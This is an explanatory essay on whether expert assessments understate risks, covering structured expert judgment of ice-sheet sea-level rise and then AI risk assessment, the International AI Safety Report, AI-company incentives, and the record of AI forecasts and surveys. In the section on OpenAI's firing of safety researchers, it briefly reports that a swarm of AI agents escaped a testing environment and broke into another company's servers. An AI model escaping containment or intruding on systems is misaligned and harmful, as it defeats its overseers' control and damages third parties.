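Colson and Cooke (2018) explain the method in *Expert Elicitation*. For each uncertain quantity, an expert gives a middle value and a 90% range, with a 5% chance that the truth falls below the range and a 5% chance that it falls above. Experts do this for the quantities of interest, such as sea level in 2100, and for test questions from their own field whose answers the analysts already know or will soon learn.

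The test questions produce two scores. One measures calibration, the match between stated probabilities and results. An expert's 90% ranges should miss about one answer in ten. A well-calibrated expert will miss three or more out of ten about 7% of the time by chance, but five or more only about 0.2% of the time. Calibration also requires about half the answers to fall above the expert's middle values, so an expert whose estimates are usually too low will score badly.

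The other score rewards narrow ranges. An estimate that 5% to 10% of a population has been exposed to a hazard is more helpful than an estimate of 3% to 90%, provided both experts are well calibrated. Analysts give no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff and weight the rest by the product of their two scores. Calibration scores vary far more than scores for narrowness, so experts can't make up for frequent misses by giving narrow ranges.

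*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reports that only 133 of 516 experts in 49 studies were calibrated well enough to pass a standard statistical test. Reputation is a poor guide to which experts will pass. In studies that Colson and Cooke review, experts' ratings of one another matched experience and publication records but not performance on the test questions.

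To check whether the weights help, Cooke and his colleagues calculated them from about 80% of the test questions and tried them on the rest. The weighted combination beat a simple average of the experts in 42 of the 49 studies. It won because its ranges were narrower, but its average calibration score was slightly worse (0.43 compared with 0.54). Someone who mainly worries that experts leave out extreme outcomes could reasonably prefer the simple average.

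### Twenty-two experts on the ice sheets

*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to Greenland and Antarctica. Cooke was a co-author, as was Michael Oppenheimer, who had co-written the least-drama paper. In early 2018 the team held two-day workshops in Washington and near London for 22 ice-sheet specialists. The specialists discussed the questions together but gave their answers privately, including their answers to 16 test questions. On the second day they saw the combined results and could revise their answers, but few did.

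Eight of the 22 experts passed the calibration cutoff, and the final estimates use only their answers. If the world is 5°C warmer than before industrialization by 2100, the median estimate is that the ice sheets will add 51 cm to sea level, with a 90% range of 7 to 178 cm. At 2°C, the median is 26 cm and the range is 3 to 81 cm.

The IPCC's 2013 report gave a likely range of 6 to 35 cm for the ice sheets under very high emissions. A likely range is by definition narrower than a 90% range. After adjusting for this difference and for temperature, Bamber and colleagues put the top of the experts' likely range at 94 cm, almost three times the IPCC's 35 cm.

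In 2021 the IPCC again gave a likely range for total sea level rise. It judged that the available methods disagreed too much to give a 90% range. *Fusion of Probabilistic Projections of Sea-Level Rise* (Grandey, Dauwels and colleagues, 2024) constructed one, using the IPCC's standard model projections for the middle and the most extreme of its alternative projections for the ends. One of those alternatives uses the answers of Bamber's experts.

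| Total sea level rise by 2100, very high emissions or 5°C | Likely range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2013 | 0.52–0.98 m | None given |
| Bamber and colleagues, 2019 | 0.79–1.74 m | 0.62–2.38 m |
| IPCC, 2021 | 0.63–1.01 m | None given |
| Grandey and colleagues, 2024 | 0.6–0.9 m | 0.5–1.9 m |

Grandey and colleagues estimated a 16% chance of more than a meter of sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions. The four methods they drew on gave chances ranging from 2% to 51%, so whether a planner with a 5% threshold acts could depend on the method used.

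### Objections to the ice-sheet estimate

The experts may have been too worried in 2018. Bamber and colleagues say that the high values probably reflect then-recent research, including the 2016 paper on collapsing ice cliffs. Robert DeConto, who co-wrote that paper, took part in the Washington workshop. He and his colleagues later cut their estimate for this century by about two-thirds. *Sea-level projections, adaptation planning, and actionable science* (Lipscomb, Behar and Morrison, 2025) argues that planners should not have spent money based on the 2016 projection. It recommends using such low-confidence claims to test plans, but not to decide what to build now. The IPCC also classes the experts' estimates as low-confidence, so the same advice would apply to them.

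Doing well on the test questions may not show that someone can predict the ice sheets of 2100. In an earlier study of this kind, one question asked how much mass Iceland's main ice caps had gained or lost in a single year. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* notes that it is hard to calibrate experts on processes nobody has observed. The questions also can't reveal a fear of sounding alarmist. Newspapers won't ridicule a scientist for a wrong guess about Iceland, so someone could answer that question candidly and still hold back about 2100.

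The weights can be unstable too. When Cooke and his colleagues recalculated them from 13 of the 16 test questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one version. For seven of them, that weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which questions were left out. Bamber and colleagues, by contrast, found that dropping any one expert or question made little difference to their scores. They had kept eight experts rather than the two who would have given the best combined score, which probably made the result steadier.

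De Vries and van de Wal (2015), in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, showed how much the results can depend on the analysts' choices. They reanalyzed a 2013 study in which Bamber and Willy Aspinall had put the top of the 90% range for the ice sheets at 84 cm. Using the same expert answers, they got 53 cm by weighting all the experts equally, and 117 cm by keeping the original weights but fitting a different curve to the three numbers for each ice sheet. They also complained that the weighting hid how much the experts disagreed.

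Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in a commentary that the 53 cm came from averaging the experts' percentiles, a method that had failed a standard calibration test in 18 of 33 studies. That is a good reason to distrust the 53 cm, but it does not explain why 84 cm is better than 117 cm. They accepted that other analysts could choose other curves.

Weighting experts by score does not always raise the estimate. In a very small trial before the 2018 workshops, nine experts estimated sea-level rise from the ice sheets under 3°C of warming. Weighting them equally gave a median of 58 cm, while using only the two best-calibrated experts gave 31 cm.

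### Widening a range

A reader can use the same idea without a workshop if an expert or organization has published enough ranges to check. In an invented example, an expert has given 90% ranges for 20 quantities, and only 12 of the ranges (60%) contained the true value. The expert now gives a 90% range of 40 to 80 cm for sea level rise.

If the expert's errors follow a bell curve centered on the middle estimate, a range that contains 60% of outcomes extends 0.84 standard deviations to each side, and a true 90% range extends 1.64. The corrected range is therefore about twice as wide (1.64 ÷ 0.84 = 1.95). The middle stays at 60 cm, the distance to each end grows from 20 to 39 cm, and the new range is 21 to 99 cm.

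The result is rough because it rests on only 20 questions. The expert's long-run success rate could easily be 40%, which would mean multiplying the width by 3.1, or 80%, which would mean multiplying it by 1.3. The bell curve may also be the wrong shape. Ice sheets can lose far more ice than expected but can't gain nearly as much, so errors may be larger on the high side. Widening the range proportionally instead of in centimeters gives 29 to 111 cm.

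### Shifting a range

Widening a range corrects for overconfidence, and it lowers the bottom and raises the top. The least-drama claim, if true, would justify moving the whole range upward instead. A 60% success rate is no evidence for an upward shift, because it counts misses in both directions. If the truth was above the range in four of the expert's eight misses and below it in the other four, the middle estimates may be fine.

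If all eight misses were too low, the case for a shift would be strong, because misses equally likely to go either way would all fall on the same side less than 1% of the time. A split of five and three would be almost no evidence of one, because chance alone produces a split at least that uneven 73% of the time. Counting how often the truth was above the middle estimate across all 20 questions is a better test. For an unbiased expert, that would happen on 15 or more questions only about 2% of the time. As with climate projections, these calculations assume that the questions are independent.

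The shift should equal the expert's average error. Suppose the truth was on average 15 cm above the expert's middle estimates, and the expert's typical error (the root mean square) was about 24 cm. The reader should then move a new middle estimate of 60 cm to 75 cm. The range now needs less widening, since the old ranges looked too narrow partly because they were too low. Removing the 15 cm bias from the typical error leaves about 19 cm (√(24² − 15²)), so the corrected 90% range is 44 to 106 cm. Shifting the range and also widening it for the full 24 cm would give 36 to 114 cm, which counts the bias twice.

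The real record does not support a calculation this precise, because the IPCC's low estimates for the ice sheets mostly reflect one repeated omission. That omission is a reason to check carefully how a new report treats ice, but a reader can't use it to work out how many centimeters to add to its projection.

### Correcting twice

Readers who correct a new report for the errors in past ones may repeat a correction that its authors have already made. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that past estimates had to be multiplied by 1.25 to match what happened. The scientists writing a new report know this, so when their models give 80 cm, they publish 100 cm. A reader who also knows about the past errors multiplies by 1.25 again and plans for 125 cm. If 100 cm was right, the reader has overshot by a quarter, and an engineer may add a further safety margin to the sea wall.

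This could easily happen with sea level. The 2013 report included an estimate of the changes in ice flow that the 2007 table left out, and the top of the range for very high emissions rose from 0.59 to 0.98 meters. RealClimate's *Sea level in the IPCC 6th assessment report (AR6)* reports that the projections for 2100 rose again in 2021. Someone who adds a margin today because of the 2007 table is correcting an omission that the IPCC addressed in 2013.

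Readers can also overcorrect the extreme figures. The IPCC says its low-confidence range already includes both structured expert judgment and the ice-cliff model. A reader who starts from the 2021 warning that a rise approaching 2 meters cannot be ruled out, then adds more because Bamber's experts were worried, counts those experts' judgment twice. Starting from the summary could make the overcorrection larger, since Galiani and colleagues found that IPCC summaries already favor the higher figures in their sources.

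The IPCC's next assessment may go further than earlier ones. WMO's *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (2026), a workshop report from the UN's weather agency, says it will be the first with a chapter devoted to abrupt changes and unlikely but severe events. Readers will need to check what that chapter covers before adding any correction of their own.

### What a reader can check

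The chapter behind a summary usually explains what the authors included. The sea level chapter of the IPCC's 2021 report says that its likely ranges cover only processes that scientists can project with at least medium confidence. Finding such statements takes some effort. *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) points out that findings can be hard to locate if they are missing from the summaries and not in the obvious chapter. Searching the text for "excluding", "low confidence" and "cannot be ruled out" is a quick way to start.

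Readers who have a list of omitted processes should ask which way each would move the estimate. Collapsing ice cliffs would raise sea level, while heavier snowfall on Antarctica would lower it. If nearly everything on the list would make the danger worse, as with the ozone chemistry left out in 1985, the estimate is probably too low.

Authors can also leave out the connections between processes. Suppose Greenland and West Antarctica each have a 5% chance of an extreme loss of ice. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.25%. If the same warming would cause both, that chance could be as high as 5%. Bamber and colleagues asked their experts about such connections, and including them raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

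When a report says that experts disagree, their estimates are still worth looking up. The 2013 report declined to put a probability on a collapse of Antarctic ice that rests below sea level, and cited the wide spread of answers in Bamber and Aspinall's study as a sign that there was no consensus. The study gave a median of 29 cm of sea level rise from all the ice sheets by 2100, and a 5% chance of more than 84 cm. Those numbers were disputed, but they would have been more useful to a planner than a statement that there was no consensus.

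The most direct check for reticence is to compare experts' anonymous estimates with published ones, but both must assume the same warming. That rules out the survey of IPCC authors by Wynes and colleagues. Bamber and Aspinall's study comes closer to meeting this condition. Its experts answered in 2012, shortly before the IPCC published its report. Their median estimate of sea-level rise from the ice sheets was 29 cm, assuming about 3.5°C of warming. The IPCC's median was 19 cm, even though its scenario was hotter.

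We would expect that gap if the assessment was more cautious than the experts. But only 13 of the 26 people invited had answered, and the weighting gave a few of them most of the influence. A reader in 2013 had some reason to add about 10 cm to the IPCC's central estimate. Adding the same amount to the low-confidence range of 2021 would be a mistake, because that range already includes a later expert panel's estimates.

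## Do the people who assess AI risk face the same pressures?

Nobody can use the IPCC's past errors on ice sheets to work out how to correct an assessment of AI. But the pressures that Brysse and colleagues described might still apply, because they concern how experts behave when a danger is uncertain and other people are watching. Experts disagree most about the danger that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than humans, which some researchers think could kill everyone. Nobody has observed such an event, so assessors have to rely on judgment even more than climate scientists do, and pressure can affect their conclusions more.

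### Fear of looking alarmist

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, thinks his colleagues used to dismiss extinction risk partly because they feared looking alarmist. Like Shanklin's remark about climate scientists, this is one man's impression of his field. Krueger takes the danger seriously himself, so he may be too ready to think that people who disagreed had bad reasons.

Researchers who knew the field's history also had a respectable reason to distrust any argument that started from machines overtaking people. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. He was badly wrong, and funders later cut back sharply after other promises failed.

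Some evidence suggests that AI researchers were holding back. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, but few were saying so in public. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its introduction acknowledged that people could find it difficult to voice such concerns. Hundreds of researchers signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But ChatGPT had come out six months earlier, and some signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, had recently become more worried, so we can't tell how many had changed their minds and how many had only become willing to speak.

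### The smoke-filled room

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the danger for well over a decade, explained how such a silence could last. (Artificial general intelligence is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) He drew on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire, then waited up to six minutes to see whether anyone would report it.

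| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Three students | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

If three students each had an independent 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would have reported it 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). Being in a group evidently made them less likely to act.

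Yudkowsky attributed this to "the reluctance to be seen looking foolish" rather than to doubt about the fire. In his view, a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people leave when it rings because everyone knows they can do so without embarrassment. He argued that no event would serve as such an alarm for artificial general intelligence, so people waiting for one would wait too long.

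The students who had not reported the smoke gave Latané and Darley a different explanation. They said they had decided it wasn't a fire, and some took it for steam or air-conditioning vapor. They may have been making excuses. But if they were telling the truth, they had treated the others' calm as evidence and become less worried themselves. A confidential survey would reveal fears that experts are hiding, but it would not detect bias among experts who have talked each other out of their fears.

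In a 2021 reply, *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace agreed that groups can suppress people's reactions to danger but doubted that alarms work mainly by removing embarrassment. People often ignore alarms, and they often leave a burning building without one because they see the fire or someone tells them to go. She thought evidence and open discussion could gradually reduce people's reluctance to react, without a single decisive event.

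Events since then fit Grace's view better. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government for ways to slow AI if necessary. Someone who raises the subject today is one of many doing so. Fear of embarrassment probably pushed researchers toward understatement before 2023, but it can't explain much reticence about extinction now. It may still affect how high an estimate people are willing to give.

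### How the International AI Safety Report treats disagreement

The nearest equivalent to an IPCC assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit in Britain in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. According to the UK government, its principles drew on the practice of the IPCC, among others, but governments do not have to approve its summary.

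The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report. Each country at the summit and the UN could nominate one member of an advisory panel, which commented on drafts. Bengio chose the writers and tried to get the panel to agree on the content. If the panel could not agree, he decided, and members who still objected could ask for a footnote or an entry in an appendix. The UK government (2025) confirms that the first full edition followed these procedures. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that for the second edition the panel gave only technical feedback and the writers had full discretion over the content.

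A delegate therefore can't force the authors to soften a sentence by holding up the text. But governments find it easier to ignore a report they never approved.

The arrangement gives the Chair, Bengio, a great deal of influence. He signed the 2023 statement on extinction and could have selected writers who share his concern. The list of contributors to the 2026 edition does not suggest that he did. It includes Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned of extinction, but also Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology" and doubt that a sudden loss of control is likely. The list does not show how much each contributor affected the wording.

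Because the contributors are so varied, the writers often describe a disagreement instead of resolving it. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), published in May 2024, acknowledged that the experts continued to disagree on questions "minor and major". Some thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely course, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. The summary described the likelihood of losing control of AI as "debated among researchers".

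That is honest and avoids the false agreement that *Discerning Experts* criticized in climate assessments. But "debated", like the IPCC's "cannot exclude", gives a government no probability to compare with its threshold for action. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues tried to be more specific by using forecasts and scenarios from the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD.

Voting is another option. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal from Oxford for a separate UN panel, recommends notes of dissent, and approval by a two-thirds majority if an advisory council cannot reach consensus. If the panel split like the ten experts in the earlier example, with eight at 2% and two at 30%, the eight could publish 2% over the objections of the other two. Readers would then find the 30% only in the dissenting note, so the note would need to include the number and the reasons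 for it.

Delay is a more serious problem for AI than for climate. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If task length triples every year, the true figure after six months is about 70% higher than the published one (√3 = 1.73). The team has tried to reduce the delay by publishing updates between editions (such as Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, in *International AI Safety Report 2025*). Even a fearless author will understate what AI can do if the evidence is months old, which makes dangers that depend on those abilities look further away than they are.

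### When assessors work for the companies they assess

Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, but many of the people who know most about the newest AI models work for the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 safety report. None of its writers lists one of these companies as an employer, but they still depend on the companies for much of what they know about unreleased models.

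Employees of AI companies have reasons to play down a danger. They may own shares, want to keep their jobs, and like their colleagues. They also have reasons to play it up, since a safety team may get more staff and computing power if the problem looks serious.

The clearest documented pressure is to stay silent. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. The agreements are firmer evidence of pressure than most of the testimony from climate science because their terms were in writing.

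OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is harder to interpret. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both accounts. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details.

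The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. The company had brought in METR after a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into servers at another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers wrote in their letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

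Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI itself had disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report on it, so the company was not simply hiding the problem. Whoever is right, other employees may avoid permitted conversations with evaluators if they don't know exactly what the three did wrong. The researchers fear that this has already happened, though nobody has measured it.

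Senior staff at Anthropic have spoken freely about the danger. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, after three years in total at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

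It would be hard to call this erring on the side of least drama. Coxon also differs from Yudkowsky on why people carry on. Coxon thinks researchers inside the companies see the hazards clearly but expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, a worry that the people in the smoke-filled room didn't have.

These cases suggest that employees can warn about AI in general more safely than they can reveal a particular problem. Hubinger's estimate disclosed nothing about an unreleased model, while OpenAI's complaint was about sensitive information. Shortly before Thanksgiving, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released. A handful of cases at two companies can't establish a pattern, but if it is real, outside assessors will hear a lot about extinction and too little about specific failures, which are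 the evidence they most need.

### Do companies gain from talk of extinction?

Oil companies paid people to argue that climate change was not dangerous, but several AI companies warn that their own technology could be catastrophic. Critics see two ways the AI companies might profit from these warnings.

One pressure is advertising. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who predict doom and people who promise abundance both exaggerate what AI can do. An investor who hears that a product might overpower humanity may conclude that it can certainly replace a call center. The argument is plausible, but it applies best to future dangers, because a company gains little by telling customers that the model it sells today is likely to harm them.

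The other is regulatory capture, in which companies get rules that protect them from competitors. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation for the most advanced AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The legislation would include risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, and limits on how fast AI can help build better AI. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or release.

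David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called this "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that the rules impose fixed costs that large labs can absorb but the makers of small custom models cannot. If complying cost $20 million a year, for example, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales and 40% for one with $50 million.

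Sacks's arithmetic is correct, but how much it matters depends on which models the law covers. Amodei describes his proposals as legislation for frontier AI, and a rule that applied only to the largest models would exempt most small firms. It would also miss some of the dangers that worry safety advocates, such as those from smaller models that anyone can download and modify.

Sacks does not object to slowing down in itself. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. He preferred product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, over government approval.

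Some supporters of regulation are suspicious too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A delay that applied equally to every company would tend to preserve its lead. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to oppose regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

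Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that critics have accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. He also says that a reputation for responsibility helps the company recruit, and sometimes helps with customers. But VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic recently postponed releases and delayed training its next model by six weeks. These delays presumably cost it money, which is some evidence that its leaders believe what they say.

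A company that profits from AI has most to gain from saying that the technology is dangerous but the company can handle it. Amodei comes close to this in his November essay when he writes of the risks that, with the right choices, "we can make them very small". Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence is much less reassuring. They could both be right, since a plan may come later, but one would expect a chief executive to be more reassuring than a researcher.

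### Warnings from people with no product to sell

The usual reply to the charge of self-interest is that academics give the same warnings. Bengio and Russell are university professors. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on the company. Yudkowsky published his essay five years before ChatGPT, when there was no chatbot boom to promote.

This is a good answer to the claim that companies invented the danger to sell software, but it is weaker as evidence that the danger is real. Academics can also gain attention and grants from a frightening subject, and they have read many of the same arguments, so their agreement is not independent. Other academics with no product to sell disagree with them. In 2023, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in a public debate against Bengio that AI did not pose an existential threat.

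We also can't settle the matter by comparing motives. Sacks may want to protect startups and still be right about fixed costs, and Amodei may want to protect Anthropic and still be right about the danger. A motive affects only how much we learn from someone's statement.

Suppose a reader thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real, and then a company warns about it. If the company had a 90% chance of issuing the warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is no evidence either way, and the reader should stay at 10%. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss a danger because a company profits from warning about it. If the company had a 90% chance of issuing the warning when the danger was real but only a 30% chance when it was not, the probability rises to 25% (0.09 ÷ 0.36).

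The same reasoning applies to silence. Suppose employees who can speak freely would raise the alarm 90% of the time if the danger were real and 5% of the time if it were not. If they say nothing, a reader who thought the danger 10% likely can lower that estimate to about 1%. But if fear for their jobs cuts the 90% to 30%, the reader can lower it only to about 8%. Outside evaluators could make silence more informative if they have access to unreleased models and can publish their findings without the company's approval. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to its employees'.

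## Have expert assessments of AI been too cautious or too dramatic?

It is better to judge whether experts are too cautious or too dramatic by their record, because we can't infer this from their motives. We can check a forecast of what AI will be able to do by a given date when that date arrives. We can't yet check most estimates of how much harm AI will cause, and experts can be right about capabilities and wrong about harm, or the reverse.

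### Forecasts of what AI can do

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

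| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems (Todd's own forecast) | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems (Todd's own forecast) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
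| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most people's. The last row shows the largest miss. The researchers answered in December 2024, and less than two years later AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. Formal validation could take several years, but Todd reports that AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. An expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025 was less skeptical but badly divided. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the panel gave an 81% chance that AI would solve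 a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%.

The institute had found the same tendency in a tournament it ran in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various global risks. The median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. It happened in July 2025. On four questions about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts gave 24.6%.

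These are large underestimates, but an aversion to drama doesn't explain them well, because the public was further off than the experts and has no scientific reputation to protect. Todd gives more ordinary reasons for his own misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. If a score doubles every six months, it will go from 4% to 64% in two years, so even a rise from 2% to 4% can matter.

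The misses are not independent either, since faster overall progress would raise mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue together. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss. Still, the tournament's organizers chose their questions in advance, and their results point in the same direction.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some well-known predictions about AI gave dates that were much too early. In 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither prediction came true. Waymo's driverless cars now give more than half a million rides a week, Fortune reported in November 2026, but Uber alone handles hundreds of millions of trips a week worldwide. Waymo has also paused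 freeway rides for the second time this year.

Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals use AI to help read scans and still employ radiologists. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only the analysis of images. His forecast was more accurate about image analysis than about the whole job, which also includes examining patients, advising other doctors and taking responsibility for the diagnosis.

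AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts Hinton's remark as one of four misses among five settled forecasts. The other three misses were company leaders' predictions for what would happen by 2025: Dario Amodei said AI would write 90% of code, Musk said it would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman said AI agents would join the workforce. The one correct forecast was of the Olympiad gold medal. But the site tracks the "loudest public predictions", so, like a collection of failed predictions of climate apocalypse, it seldom includes people who make modest forecasts.

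The best-documented overprediction is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. It described AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised that to about 75%, a pace at which 12 months of progress in the scenario would take 16 months.

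*AI 2027* predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, but the best score was 74.5%. Other forecasters also overestimated progress on this test. But *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd.

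Forecasts of AI capability have tended to be too low, with some exceptions. Forecasters mainly underestimated benchmark results and sales, while many of the famous overpredictions were about how well AI would work in streets, hospitals and offices. This difference matters for estimates of harm because harm also depends on what AI does outside tests.

### Do surveys exaggerate the risk of extinction?

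AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023 Katja Grace, Richard Korzekwa and their colleagues got answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked some respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 who answered this version of the question. Headlines often described the median as a 5% chance that AI would wipe people out, but the question also covered futures in which people survive without power.

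*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article in Scientific American, reports criticism that the AI Impacts survey was biased toward alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some told respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders who campaign about the dangers of AI.

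Grace answers several of these criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit because they objected to the questions. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which makes it unlikely that worried researchers produced the result by volunteering in large numbers.

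This is a good defense against the charge that the sample was skewed, and skew can matter a great deal. When researchers put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. But the defense creates another problem, because if people who can't remember thinking about a subject give the same figure as everyone else, the figure may reflect how people answer such questions more than what they know about AI.

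Respondents' answers also depended on how the question was worded. One group gave a median 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment in any way. A different group gave a median 10% chance that this would happen because humans lost control of AI, although the narrower event cannot be more likely. Wording also affected the dates: respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automated only by 2116.

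People may also write 5% when they mean "very unlikely". In an experiment with members of the public, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell from a few percent to less than one in a million when the question came with examples of rare events. AI researchers are probably better with numbers, but few have practice estimating the probability of something that has never happened.

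Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that no data support such numbers. That is true, but no data support a very low number either. The surveys show that many AI researchers are unwilling to dismiss the danger, but a government can't use them to determine whether the chance is above a 5% threshold or far below it.

### What worries researchers most

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers about their concerns instead of asking them for probabilities, because the team thinks researchers have no special ability to predict the future. The team invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take part in the summer of 2024 and analyzed 4,260 responses.

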